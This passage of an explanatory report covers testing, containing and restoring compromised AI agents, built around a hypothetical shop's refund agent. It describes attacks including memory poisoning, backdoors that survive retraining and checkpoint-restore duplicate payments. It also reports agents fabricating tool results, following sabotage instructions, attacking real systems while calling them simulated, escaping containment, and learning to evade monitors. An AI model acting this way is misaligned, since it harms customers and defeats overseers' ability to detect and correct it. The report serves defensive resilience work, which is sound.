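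They also ran 5,000 simulations of each case with varied inputs. The scores spread widely, but the robot remained the riskier system. When they weakened one control at a time, poor detection and poor response raised the robot's risk most, while poor detection mattered most for the bank agent. The penalty for unobserved time made almost no difference over a period of three-quarters of a second, but it became the largest part of the score in simulations of a 12-hour hospital shift. An analyst worried about silent degradation therefore needs to study periods of hours or days.

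Karim and colleagues prove that every valid failure path with well-defined inputs produces a well-defined score. The same formula can therefore score a robot and a bank agent without changing its terms, as the simulations illustrate, but the proof and simulations do not show that the scores are accurate. The researchers leave it to future work to replace expert-assigned inputs with measurements from real deployments. The method also treats the five factors in the numerator as independent and does not yet cover several agents with overlapping controls.

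*K* counts only catastrophes that happen before the cut-off, so a control that delays a catastrophe until just after the cut-off raises *K* as much as one that prevents it. The shop should therefore calculate *K* with several cut-offs before trusting the result.

For now, the method is most useful for comparing two controls on the same failure path. If neither control changes how often attacks arrive or how bad the outcome would be, the five factors cancel out, and the comparison depends only on *K* and the penalty for unobserved time. The shop could then choose between a faster alarm and a tighter spending cap using rates it can measure, without quantifying severity.

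## How can a system be tested by making part of it fail?

A shop can measure its recovery time only after something has failed, so it can cause a failure on purpose rather than wait for a damaging attack. In *fault injection*, a tester deliberately breaks or corrupts part of a system, for example by making the payment tool time out. In *assumed-compromise testing*, the tester starts as if an attack had already succeeded, for example with the refund agent's payment password or with a false approval in the agent's memory.

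This tester assumes the failure has happened and observes what follows, while a red team mainly measures how often attacks succeed. Starting from the failure also saves work. If one fraudulent email in 500 fools the agent, a red team would have to send about 10,000 emails to observe 20 successful frauds. A tester who writes the false approval straight into the agent's memory can start every run from that point. The shop still needs the red team, because this kind of test doesn't measure how likely the email is to fool the agent.

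The tester also needs deeper access to the system. In *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyber Resilient Systems*, Beling, McDermott and colleagues (2021) point out that testers can run many standard tests by changing a system's surroundings, but must change its internal states to test resilience. Anyone can send the refund agent an email, but a shop that rents the agent from a software company may need that company's help to edit the agent's memory.

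### How to run a test

The tester first chooses the critical function and records a baseline, then introduces a fault. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a benchmark called ToolMaze, which sorts tool failures by whether they are explicit or implicit and whether they are transient or permanent. The table applies this classification to the refund agent.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
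| Explicit (the agent gets an error message) | The payment tool times out once | The order database stays offline |
| Implicit (everything looks normal) | One lookup returns another customer's order | The payment tool confirms every refund but sends no money |

The tester also needs to set the strength of the fault. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses a fault intensity from 0 to 0.5 at each step where the agent uses a tool. If that number is the chance of a fault at each step, a task with five such steps has a 41% chance of at least one fault at an intensity of 0.1, and an 83% chance at 0.3. An agent with longer tasks will therefore look less resilient unless the tester accounts for task length.

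The same experiment uses seven kinds of detectable fault, including timeouts, incomplete responses and out-of-date information. It tests silent faults separately by replacing a correct tool output with a plausible wrong one. This is sensible because an average over both kinds could hide the fact that an agent which handles timeouts well still accepts wrong outputs.

After inserting the fault, the tester checks whether it is detected, what is lost and whether the system recovers. CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, also includes steps between detection and recovery, in which somebody finds the cause and reports enough facts for whoever is responsible to fix it. An alert to the shop's manager that reads "unusual activity" might count as detection, but nobody would know from it to look in the agent's memory.

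Finally, the tester repeats the run with and without a particular safeguard. *AgentCheck* (2026) presents a tool for this, which lets developers replay the same fault on their own agent, apply a fix and check whether the failure disappears. Without the replay, they might credit the fix when the second fault was only easier to handle.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* recommends that testers report the function they protected, the baseline, the challenge, how long they watched afterwards, and the measurements that help explain the response. It also recommends reporting results under normal conditions, because a safeguard can raise resilience simply by discouraging people from using the AI. For example, if the shop sent every refund to a clerk, the agent would pass any fraud test but be of no use.

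### FOREST and FAIREST

The Pentagon has sponsored much of the work on how to plan such tests. In *Developmental Test and Evaluation (DTE&A) and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2021), the Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), which works through American universities, documents a project to develop resilience measures for testing weapons and other systems that combine computers with physical equipment. The project led to FOREST, which McDermott, Clifford and colleagues describe in *Framework for Operational Resilience in Engineering and System Test (FOREST) Part I* (2022). They focus on cyberattacks but say the method applies to any resilience concern.

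Beling and colleagues explain the idea with a system that navigates by GPS. The designers assume that an attacker has compromised the GPS, so they fit two GPS units. The system compares their outputs and, if they disagree, switches to inertial navigation, which works out position from the system's own movements. A tester can feed one unit a false position and see whether the system switches.

FOREST calls the alternative way of operating a *resilience mode*. A component called a *sentinel* monitors the system and switches it to this mode. The sentinel should be far more secure than the system it monitors, like the guard that could freeze the shop's payments.

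Standard and Beling (2023), in *Measuring Operational Resilience Pilot*, advise testers to "Observe the System rather than the Adversary". Their method is to trigger a loss, then count the hazardous actions and measure how long the hazardous state lasts, with and without the resilience mode. For the refund agent, a hazardous action would be a payment on a false claim. The hazardous state would last as long as the agent both remembered the false approval and could make payments.

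Beling and colleagues also propose a *sensed ratio*, the number of failures the system senses divided by the number the testers cause. If a tester plants 20 false approvals and the shop notices 15, the ratio is 0.75. The shop could not calculate this ratio from real attacks, because it would not know how many it had missed.

In December 2025, Virginia Tech researchers published FAIREST, an adaptation of FOREST for AI. According to SERC's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), AI needs to be tested differently because of problems such as drifting or poisoned data and decisions that are hard to explain.

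FAIREST includes an initial taxonomy of disturbances, or "catalysts", divided into adversarial and non-adversarial ones. In-Q-Tel's list similarly separates intentional incidents from unintentional ones. Testers can use the FAIREST taxonomy to decide which disturbances to include in an experiment.

The method has nine elements in three phases: resilience planning, resilient response and human-AI teaming. The elements are interconnected, so testers need not work through them in a fixed order. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026), a summary of the project, lists eight testable requirements. They closely resemble the elements of FOREST, and the table pairs the requirements with the elements by name and order. SERC's *Test and Evaluation for Cyberattack Resilience* (2023) explains that FOREST also includes retesting after an attack.

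| FOREST | FAIREST | Question for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Degradation detection | How soon does anybody notice wrong refunds? |
| Isolation | Root cause attribution | Can staff trace them to the note in the agent's memory? |
| Options | Response | What can the shop do besides switching the agent off? |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | Which of those options would work today? |
| Confidence | Operator confidence | Do the clerks trust the fallback enough to use it? |
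| Readiness | Operator readiness | Are trained clerks on duty? |
| Execution | Execution assurance | Does the switch work, and is the service stable afterwards? |
| Retesting | Retesting | Does the same false approval still work after the repair? |

Three of the eight requirements concern the operators or the choice they face, so testing the software alone would not show whether those three are met.

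The researchers demonstrated FAIREST in a simulation in which several agents crossed a minefield with reduced visibility. The strategy based on FAIREST encountered fewer mines than the degraded model. SERC's summary does not give the number of mines or any result for clear conditions, so readers can't tell how much of the lost performance the strategy recovered.

Reduced visibility is also a fairly mild disturbance, because fog does not adapt to the agents' response. FAIREST leaves cyberattacks to future work, along with the threshold values a model should meet, so for now it is more useful for deciding what to test than for deciding whether a model passes.

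### Agents whose tools fail

When a tool fails, a software agent may try again, find another way, ask for help, or invent the result it was supposed to fetch. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) studies invented results. In its testbed, agents run real operating-system commands. A program intercepts the first call to a chosen tool and makes it fail, and makes later calls fail too if the fault is meant to persist. The testers know the true result, so they can tell when an agent has made one up.

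The experiment found that agents do not reliably recover just by reflecting on their own work. The paper also cites a 2026 benchmark by Gupta, which compared two common agent designs. ReAct agents alternate between reasoning and acting, while Reflexion agents also review their earlier attempts. The Reflexion agents were less robust under a combination of stresses.

This is probably because an agent learns nothing new by rereading its own answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* instead uses a monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools returned. After a failed payment, the refund agent should also check the bank's record before deciding whether the customer still needs to be refunded.

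Developers often add automatic retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance for the agent. That should help with a brief timeout, but not with a database that stays offline. Retrying can even do harm. If a refund payment went through and only the confirmation was lost, the customer might be refunded twice. Testers should therefore use the same retry settings as the live system and count payments in the bank's records.

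Some benchmarks use faults that arise naturally instead of inserting them. MCP-Atlas, which *Same Error, Different Recovery* also describes, connects agents to live servers that impose real usage limits and return data in unexpected formats. These failures are more realistic than inserted ones, but testers can't easily reproduce a failure to compare two safeguards.

The same fault can lead to the same outcome for different reasons. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that an agent may see evidence of the error in time, see it only after acting on the error, or never see it. Suppose the refund agent pays £500 instead of £50 because of a corrupted order record. If it had opened the customer's correct receipt before paying, it overlooked the evidence, and the shop needs a better agent or an independent check. If nothing it opened showed the right price, a better agent might have made the same mistake, and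 the shop should give it a second source for the price. Testers have to read the whole log to find out which happened.

### Teams with a faulty agent

A shop might also use separate agents to read emails, check orders and make payments. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested how such teams cope when one member is faulty. They ran six existing multi-agent systems on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each faulty without telling the others. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 trick arithmetic questions, 100 translations and 80 comparisons of chatbot answers.

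The researchers created the faults in two ways. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but introduces errors that are hard to spot. AutoInject changes the agent's messages before they reach the other agents, by default corrupting a fifth of the lines in every message. AutoInject lets testers set exactly how strong the fault is.

| Team structure | Communication | Average drop in performance |
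|---|---|---|
| Linear | A → B → C | 23.7% |
| Flat | A ↔ B ↔ C | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A → (B ↔ C) | 5.5% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams do better because a senior agent sees several answers to the same sub-task and can reject a bad one. If so, having several answers may matter more than the hierarchy. In the three-agent linear team, the faulty agent was the only coder, so the team had no other version of the code to compare.

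The size of the gap is less certain, because the study had only two systems of each structure, and one linear and one flat system did only programming. Faults reduced performance most on programming, by an average of 22.6%, compared with 9.9% for arithmetic, 5.4% for the comparisons and 4.7% for translation. Refunds are probably more like programming than translation in this respect, because one wrong digit can send money to the wrong account.

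Huang and colleagues also tried to repair the systems by telling every agent to challenge the messages it received and by adding an inspector to review and correct messages. In the best result, the two measures together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance in the two more vulnerable systems. However, an inspector running on the same model as the other agents may miss the same errors they do.

Today's models are far more capable than GPT-4o, so the exact percentages are out of date, but better models do not necessarily make safer teams. Rewritten instructions lowered the GPT-3.5 teams' performance by 11.4 points and the GPT-4o teams' by 18.2, because GPT-4o was better at following the order to sabotage. Corrupted messages hurt both about equally. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* describes MAS-FIRE, a 2026 method by Jia and colleagues that widens the range of faults by also disrupting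 how messages travel between agents.

### Scores for recovery

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compile metrics from across the research on agents. Among them is *multi-step task resilience*, the percentage of multi-step tasks in which an agent recovers by itself from an initial error or ambiguity:

MTR = (tasks with successful self-recovery / all multi-step tasks) × 100

This score can reward an agent for making mistakes. The two agents below are hypothetical.

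| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step tasks | 100 | 100 |
| Tasks with an error | 10 | 50 |
| Tasks recovered | 9 | 30 |
| MTR | 9% | 30% |
| Share of errors recovered | 90% | 60% |
| Tasks completed | 99 | 80 |

Agent A is better in every way that matters to a customer, but its MTR is less than a third of B's. Dividing by the number of tasks with an error fixes this. So does inserting the same fault into every task, since the two denominators are then equal.

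*Fault robustness* is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 96% to 84% scores 0.875, while one that falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9 despite getting more than half its tasks wrong with faults. The shop therefore needs to see both accuracies as well as the ratio. The cap also hides any improvement. Huang and colleagues found a few cases where inserting errors improved results, including a debating team whose score on the chatbot comparisons rose by up to 12.1%.

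Lassiter and Bent also include an agent's average success across several disturbances and its *worst-case success*, which counts a task only if the agent completes it under every disturbance. If an agent attempts each task under five different disturbances and always fails under exactly one of them, its average is 80% and its worst case is 0%. The average is a fair guide when faults are random, but a fraudster can look for the disturbance that makes the agent fail.

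The *human intervention rate* is the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct something. It helps distinguish an agent that recovers by itself from one that relies on a clerk's help. But a low rate isn't always good, because the refund agent should ask for help with a claim it can't verify.

### What a test can miss

Results vary between runs, as Anthropic found when it reran its research model, so a single successful recovery is weak evidence. A system that fails to recover one time in ten would still recover 20 times in a row about 12% of the time. The shop would need 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in twenty.

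Lassiter and Bent's compendium includes a score for this variation, but when results are either success or failure, its printed formula scores a task that succeeds nine times in ten almost the same as one that succeeds five times in ten. The accompanying instructions describe a better calculation, which divides the variance by 0.25 and gives the two tasks scores of about 0.6 and −0.1.

A simulated compromise may be milder than a real one. Huang and colleagues set up GPT-3.5 agents to sabotage their teams' work, but some failed to introduce errors or made corrections when teammates asked. A real attacker would keep trying. The shop can simulate an attack more realistically by giving a skilled tester the agent's password and a day to do as much damage as possible in a copy of the system.

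An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, perhaps because every customer has an invented name and every order is for exactly £100. Conversely, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. Realistic emails help, but nobody can be sure what an agent will infer from them. This is less of a problem when testing a spending cap, because the cap blocks the same payments whatever the agent believes.

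*AgentCheck* treats another model's grades of the test results only as secondary evidence, because automated judges are themselves unreliable. For example, a bank record is better evidence of whether a refund went to the right person.

Tests can also do real damage, as Anthropic's hacking tests did. Before inserting a fault, testers should check for themselves that the test system is isolated. They should also keep a list, outside the system, of everything they plant, and afterwards remove every item on it from both the agent's memory and the backups. Otherwise, restoring the system later could bring back a false approval that the shop itself wrote for the test.

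### A test plan for the refund agent

The plan below tests one compromise and one safeguard.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Critical function | Honest customers get a correct answer within a day |
| Test system | A copy of the agent with a dummy payment tool and no outside connection except to the model supplier |
| Baseline | A week of past emails with the personal details changed, which the agent answers with 98% accuracy |
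| Compromise | A false approval in memory that makes the agent pay five fraudulent refunds of £200 an hour, evenly spaced |
| Safeguard | A guard that freezes payments after three refunds in an hour without a matching return |
| Automated runs | 59 with the guard and 59 without it, each covering a working day |
| Staff exercises | Two, each lasting up to three working days, with clerks who don't know when the fraud will start |
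| Stop rule | End the test if any payment or message to a customer leaves the test system |

The thresholds are illustrative. A real shop would set them before the first run, based on its impact tolerance, which is the most disruption it has decided it can accept.

| Measure | Pass threshold | Where to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a normal day with the guard on | At least 97% | Automated runs without the compromise |
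| Time to detect | At most 1 hour after the first fraudulent payment | Automated runs |
| Time to contain | At most 10 minutes after detection | Automated runs |
| Blast radius | The agent can reach only the orders of the person whose email it is answering | Automated runs |
| Lowest function | At least 40% of normal | Staff exercises |
| Time to a trusted state | At most 3 working days | Staff exercises |
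| Share of fraudulent payments reversed | At least 75% by value | Staff exercises, with a simulated bank |
| Residual harm | At most £300 | Staff exercises |

The money thresholds are consistent with each other. In the 70 minutes allowed for detection and containment, the agent could make at most six fraudulent payments, worth £1,200. Reversing three-quarters of that would leave a loss of £300. The guard should keep the loss lower, since the third fraudulent refund would trigger it after 24 minutes.

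The automated part passes only if the agent meets its thresholds in all 59 runs with the guard. The runs without the guard show how much of the result is due to the guard. Two staff exercises are too few for statistics, but they can reveal a missing password or a clerk who has never used the bank's reversal form.

The shop should then raise and lower the strength of the attack. At two fraudulent refunds an hour, the guard might never react, and the agent could pay out £3,200 in an eight-hour day, far more than under the stronger attack. The shop would need another check to catch that, such as a clerk reviewing a few random refunds every hour. It should also repeat the test with a payment tool that confirms refunds without sending them, and with the model supplier offline, because a guard that watches for excess payments would detect neither problem.

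## How is a compromised AI system contained and restored?

Suppose a clerk discovers on Wednesday morning that the refund agent has been paying a fraudster. The staff have to stop or restrict the agent, revoke its credentials, find out what it touched, preserve the evidence, rebuild it from sound parts, reverse its actions where they can, verify the result and restart it. These steps overlap, but some have to wait for others. For example, if the staff wipe the agent's memory before copying it, they lose the best record of how the fraud began.

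### Stopping the agent

The shop could take away the agent's payment tool and let it keep answering questions about orders. But a fraudster who can still influence the agent might get it to email out other customers' addresses, so the staff would also have to block outgoing mail. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises companies to draw up a decision tree in advance, showing what they can isolate without stopping the business and what harm doing nothing would cause.

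Responders also have to decide when to act. *Recovery and Aftermath*, by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues, describes recovery practice at Google and reports that security responders generally prefer to understand an attack fully before removing the attacker. In one example, a team rebuilds six compromised machines without knowing how the attacker got in. The attacker, still inside another machine, notices that the six have gone offline and may destroy the rest of the system.

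Responders would act sooner against an attacker who is already stealing data or destroying systems. The refund agent is losing the shop money every hour, so the shop should freeze payments at once and investigate afterwards. The staff should also discuss their plans somewhere the agent can't read. If they use the shared mailbox, the fraudster may learn what they know.

### Why isolating one machine may not be enough

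Disconnecting the infected computer often stops the damage from an ordinary break-in. But an AI agent does much of its work through accounts with other companies, and those accounts stay open after its own computer is disconnected. A thief who has copied the refund agent's access token, a digital pass that lets software use an account, can keep using the payment service from another computer. A forwarding rule the agent created in the mailbox keeps sending out customers' messages, and a refund already scheduled still goes out.

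Participants in a NIST workshop in May 2026 raised this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, the workshop report identifies "authorization-scoped containment" as an area that needs more attention. This means basing containment on what the agent has permission to do, instead of on a machine or a section of the network. The shop would cancel the agent's access to the bank, the mailbox and the order database, wherever the agent or the thief was.

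Cleaning up after a real intrusion can take a lot of work. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions after the July break-in, and the attack involved four accounts across four outside services, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

The shop can't revoke credentials it has forgotten about. Saul recommends keeping a list of every identity an agent uses, including its roles, service accounts, keys and any tokens that let it act for someone else. Revocation is harder when agents delegate work. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) warn that if a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if it still had permission. After revoking a credential, staff should therefore try to use it and check that it fails.

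They also need to look for things the agent left behind. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, lists new app permissions, published software packages, code changes, automatic links between services and notes for other agents. It adds that the October 2026 practices from NIST and its partner agencies call for an AI lab to revoke only the credentials it controls. An outside company that an agent has broken into must revoke its own credentials, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI asked it to.

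### Preserving the evidence

SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of evidence to collect before anything changes:

- the prompt and context the agent was working from
- the tools and abilities it had
- its actions and the decisions that led to them
- who gave it authority, and for what
- where its outputs went
- its configuration at the time

The refund agent's outputs are easy to overlook. If it marked a fraudulent refund as approved, that mark may have passed into the shop's accounts, where it could be mistaken for a person's decision in a later check. According to National Law Review, the October practices also call for keeping records of actions that the controls rejected. A record of a blocked payment to an unfamiliar account could help investigators identify the fraudster.

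Good records matter more for AI than for most software because, as participants in the NIST workshop noted, an AI incident can be hard to reproduce. Investigators should also check the agent's explanation of its own behaviour against the bank's records.

Logs can also expire. Companies typically keep them for 90 days, according to TechRadar's article. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, so a website with 90-day logs would have had nine days left to save the evidence.

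Perry and colleagues recommend assigning the investigation and the recovery to different people, who share what they find. A shop with three clerks could hire a specialist to investigate while the clerks handle refunds.

### Where a compromise can persist

Restarting an agent clears some of an attacker's influence and leaves the rest. The table lists six places to check.

| Place | What may remain | What restoring it requires |
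|---|---|---|
| Conversation context, the text the model is working from | The fraudulent email, or a summary of it | Start a new session and carry nothing over |
| Long-term memory | The false approval, and later notes based on it | Return to a copy from before the first bad entry, or start empty |
| Retrieval database, the documents the agent searches | A fake refund policy | Remove it and rebuild the search index from checked documents |
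| Tools and plug-ins | Malicious code, or a misleading description of what a tool does | Reinstall checked versions and read their descriptions |
| Credentials | Copies of passwords and tokens | Revoke them and issue new ones from a clean system |
| Model weights | Hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off | Replace the weights with a trusted copy |

A compromise in memory or the retrieval database can stay inactive for a long time. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on attacks against AI agents and identifies 34 attacks on memory and retrieval, 31 of which take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted material. For example, a planted note about concert ticket refunds would have no effect until someone asked for a refund. Normal behaviour on the first day after a restart is therefore weak evidence that the agent is clean.

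Memory is also hard to clean entry by entry, because one false entry can produce others. After reading the false approval, the agent might have written a second note describing the fraudster as a trusted customer. Deleting the approval would leave that note in place. The staff could find it if the agent had recorded the source of every memory. Otherwise they would do better to restore an earlier copy of the memory, even though they would lose some legitimate notes.

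The staff then have to decide how far back to restore the system. If the first fraudulent email arrived on Monday morning, Sunday's backup should be safe, unless the fraudster tried something earlier that nobody noticed. Perry and colleagues advise rebuilding large parts of a system from scratch if investigators cannot date the attacker's changes. They also warn that the program used for restoring backups may be compromised, in which case the staff must repair it first.

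Restoring old software can reopen the hole that the attacker used. A company that installed the compromised version of LiteLLM, for instance, might have saved it in its standard setup and would then reinstall it with everything else. Tools can also pass inspection and turn malicious once in use, as Truong-Le and colleagues describe. A digital signature shows where a tool came from but not whether its instructions are harmless, so it doesn't solve this problem.

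Operators should clean the system that stores credentials before issuing new ones. If the fraudster can still read the shop's password store, they can read the new passwords too. The shop can revoke the old passwords immediately and leave the agent without access until the password store is clean.

### Can retraining clean a model's weights?

The fraudulent email doesn't change the refund agent's weights, so the shop can usually leave them alone. Recovery is harder for a company that has trained a model on data an attacker tampered with. The model may have acquired a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by certain inputs. It might handle refunds correctly for months and then approve any claim containing an odd phrase the attacker chose.

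The most dependable remedy is to replace the weights with a copy from before the tampering. The company can compare hashes to confirm that nobody has altered this copy since. A matching hash doesn't prove that the original model was sound, though, because a downloaded model may have contained a backdoor from the start.

If no clean copy exists, the company might retrain the model on clean data. Truong-Le and colleagues discuss a test of this approach against BadAgent, an attack that uses fine-tuning (additional training) to plant a backdoor in an agent's model. They rate the protection that fine-tuning on clean data provides as "limited", the lowest of their three grades. They also cite research showing that backdoors in a pretrained model can survive when developers adapt it to new tasks.

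These results concern particular attacks and don't show that retraining always fails. But there is reason to expect difficulty in general, because a backdoored model already gives the right answers when the trigger is absent, so training on ordinary examples may have little to correct.

Another option is unlearning, which is meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning is hard to target at a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows. It is also hard to check whether it worked, because the model could answer 10,000 normal emails correctly even if the backdoor was still there. A company that relies on either method should keep treating the model as suspect, for example by leaving tight payment limits in place.

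### Undoing what the agent did

Restoring the agent to its state on Sunday does not bring back the money it paid out on Monday. The shop has to reverse those payments separately, using the bank's records, and write to the customers the agent wrongly refused. If the agent sent the fraudster a list of addresses, the shop can only warn the people on it.

An action can have lasting effects even if it is cancelled. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. If the booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, the first restaurant still has the address.

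Reversing too much also does harm. In the earlier example of a 12-hour fraud, the agent made 60 fraudulent payments while handling 1,140 honest requests. If the shop cancelled everything the agent did that day, it would stop the fraud but also harm many honest customers. The shop needs to identify the fraudulent payments first, which is another reason to preserve the logs.

### Actions repeated after a restore

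Many agent products can save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state at one moment, and return to it after an error. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can cause a second payment:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank sends the money.
2. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a faulty reply, which crashes the agent.
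3. The agent's software restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no memory of having paid.
4. The agent tries again with a new reference number. The bank sees a new transaction, and Bob receives another $500.

Banks normally prevent this by ignoring a second request with the same reference. That works with ordinary programs, which resend exactly the same request, but a language model writes the request afresh and may change it. Even with the model's deliberate randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change the text. Bob can repeat the trick, and each payment will look legitimate by itself.

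Zheng and colleagues tested this on the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without a restore did. Ten trials are enough to show that the danger is real, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in normal use, because the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the irreversible action.

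Users have reported similar problems. Zheng and colleagues found complaints across 12 agent frameworks about repeated actions and other side effects, including emails sent twice and customers charged repeatedly. Google warns in its own framework's documentation that rewinding an agent cannot undo what it did to outside systems.

A restore can also let an agent reuse a permission. In another of their examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The attack worked in both trials when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals.

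*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a related attack on a coding agent. The agent removes malicious code from a project, checks the result and records that the project has passed. Someone then restores the earlier files, which brings back the malicious code but leaves the record of the successful check in place, so the agent can release the code as safe. Both attacks leave parts of the system in states from different times. A company restoring an agent therefore has to decide which records must be rolled back with it and which, such as the list of used approvals, must never be rolled back.

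Zheng and colleagues propose a program called ACRFence that would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent requested the same payment again, ACRFence would return the old result without paying. If the request differed in substance, for example by naming another recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. The researchers have not yet built the program and acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker.

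The refund shop could use a simpler method, in which an ordinary program creates each payment's reference from the order number and the item returned. A second refund for the same pair of shoes would then carry the same reference no matter how the model worded the request, so the bank would reject it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, argues that developers too often add rollback as a feature without securing it. A restored agent should not have more authority than it had before, and it needs a record of which outside effects it cannot reverse.

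### Checks before the restart

One of the ten October 2026 practices covers recovery. The document's title uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to use it for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but a shop could also use most of the recovery advice.

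According to National Law Review's summary, an organisation should first rebuild from verified baselines of the model's weights, the software around the model, the tool settings and the container images (packaged copies of the software an agent runs in). It should also fix any weakness the agent exploited, or report it to whoever can.

Next, the shop should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work. Even if the rebuilt agent is sound, a monitor that somebody turned off during the clean-up may still be off. The shop should therefore press the off switch and check that payments stop.

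The organisation should then check that its strengthened controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. The shop could feed the agent's recorded actions to the new guard and see whether the guard freezes payments. This tests the guard directly and gives much the same result each time if the guard follows fixed rules. The shop could instead send the fraudulent email to the restored agent, which tests the whole system but needs many runs because the agent's response may vary.

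Anthropic ran a replay of the first kind when it checked its newer monitors against its own break-ins, and found that one monitor still missed one case. Passing a replay is only a minimum. Perry and colleagues also recommend looking for variants of an attack, such as the same flaw in another program. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped again in July through a flaw that the company's responders had not closed.

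The organisation should also record its decision to restart and the remaining risk. The shop's staff might record that they have replaced the agent's memory and passwords but never found out how the fraudster learned the format of its internal notes, and that the manager accepts this risk with a daily refund limit of £500. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that training and deployment should resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

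The last piece of advice applies to incidents during training. The agencies call it "training-safe recovery", meaning that the repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that caused the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model every time a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model might learn to follow the rule, or it might learn to break the rule in ways the monitor misses. The monitor would raise fewer alarms in both cases. A more cautious developer could return to a checkpoint from before the incident, fix the faulty test environment and keep some monitors out of the training process so that their results remain informative.

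### How much research covers recovery?

Research on securing agents has concentrated on stages other than containment and restoration. For *Agents of Chaos*, published in November 2026, Truong-Le and colleagues screened 186 sources, with a cutoff of July 2026, and kept 98, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. Two people coded the sources independently, and the team settled disagreements by going back to the texts. They counted 452 distinct safeguards.

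| Type of safeguard | Examples | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Input checks, lists of permitted tools | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detective | Scanners, monitoring of tool use | 141 | 31.2% |
| Containment | Isolation, limited credentials | 48 | 10.6% |
| Corrective | Cleaning memory, rolling back software | 14 | 3.1% |
| Recovery | Revoking access, notifying people affected | 2 | 0.4% |

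Much of what this section calls recovery falls under "corrective" in the review, so the figure of two makes the gap look larger than it is. The last two rows together contain 16 safeguards, or 3.5% of the total.

The review's method probably lowers that number. The review only included sources that reported an attack, which excludes work on restoring agents after accidental faults. Its listed search terms include "safeguard" and "defense" but not "recovery" or "rollback". The coders also often disagreed about a safeguard's type. Before resolving their differences, they agreed on 69% of the safeguards that could be compared, a score of 0.41 after correcting for chance agreement.

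Even so, these problems can't easily explain such a large imbalance. If the true number of corrective and recovery safeguards were three times as high, it would still be far below the number of preventive ones. *Always-On Agents* also found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism.

The count describes published research, so it doesn't show how many companies can restore their agents. A company with good ordinary backups would not appear in it. A large number of preventive safeguards also doesn't mean that prevention works well. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 links between a safeguard and an attack it was meant to address. Researchers had directly tested 278 of them, and only 32 showed strong protection.

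### Adapting after an incident

Once the agent is running again, the shop's staff can make the same fraud harder to repeat through changes they can inspect. Besides refusing approvals by email, they might keep the fraudulent message as a permanent test and review unusual refunds sooner.

An agent with a long-term memory may also change its own behaviour. Jenkins and colleagues warn that an agent that does this after a mistake may create new vulnerabilities or change in ways nobody wanted. For example, the refund agent might respond to the fraud by trusting only claims whose email includes a clerk's name. The old trick would stop working, but anyone who knew a clerk's name could get a refund, and honest customers who didn't would be turned away.

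The warning is the judgement of an expert workshop and isn't based on an experiment, but it describes a practical problem with verification. If staff check the agent on Thursday and it writes itself a new rule on Friday, their check no longer covers the agent customers are dealing with. Jenkins and colleagues consider one-time certification insufficient for such systems and suggest fixed rules for the most sensitive actions. For instance, the refund agent could learn to write clearer emails while an ordinary program enforced the payment limit.

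The shop could also let the agent propose new rules without applying them. Staff would test each proposal on the original fraud, some variants of it and a sample of honest emails, then save each approved version so that they could return to the previous one. They should review proposals in batches, because a clerk who has to approve every small change one at a time will soon click "yes" without reading.

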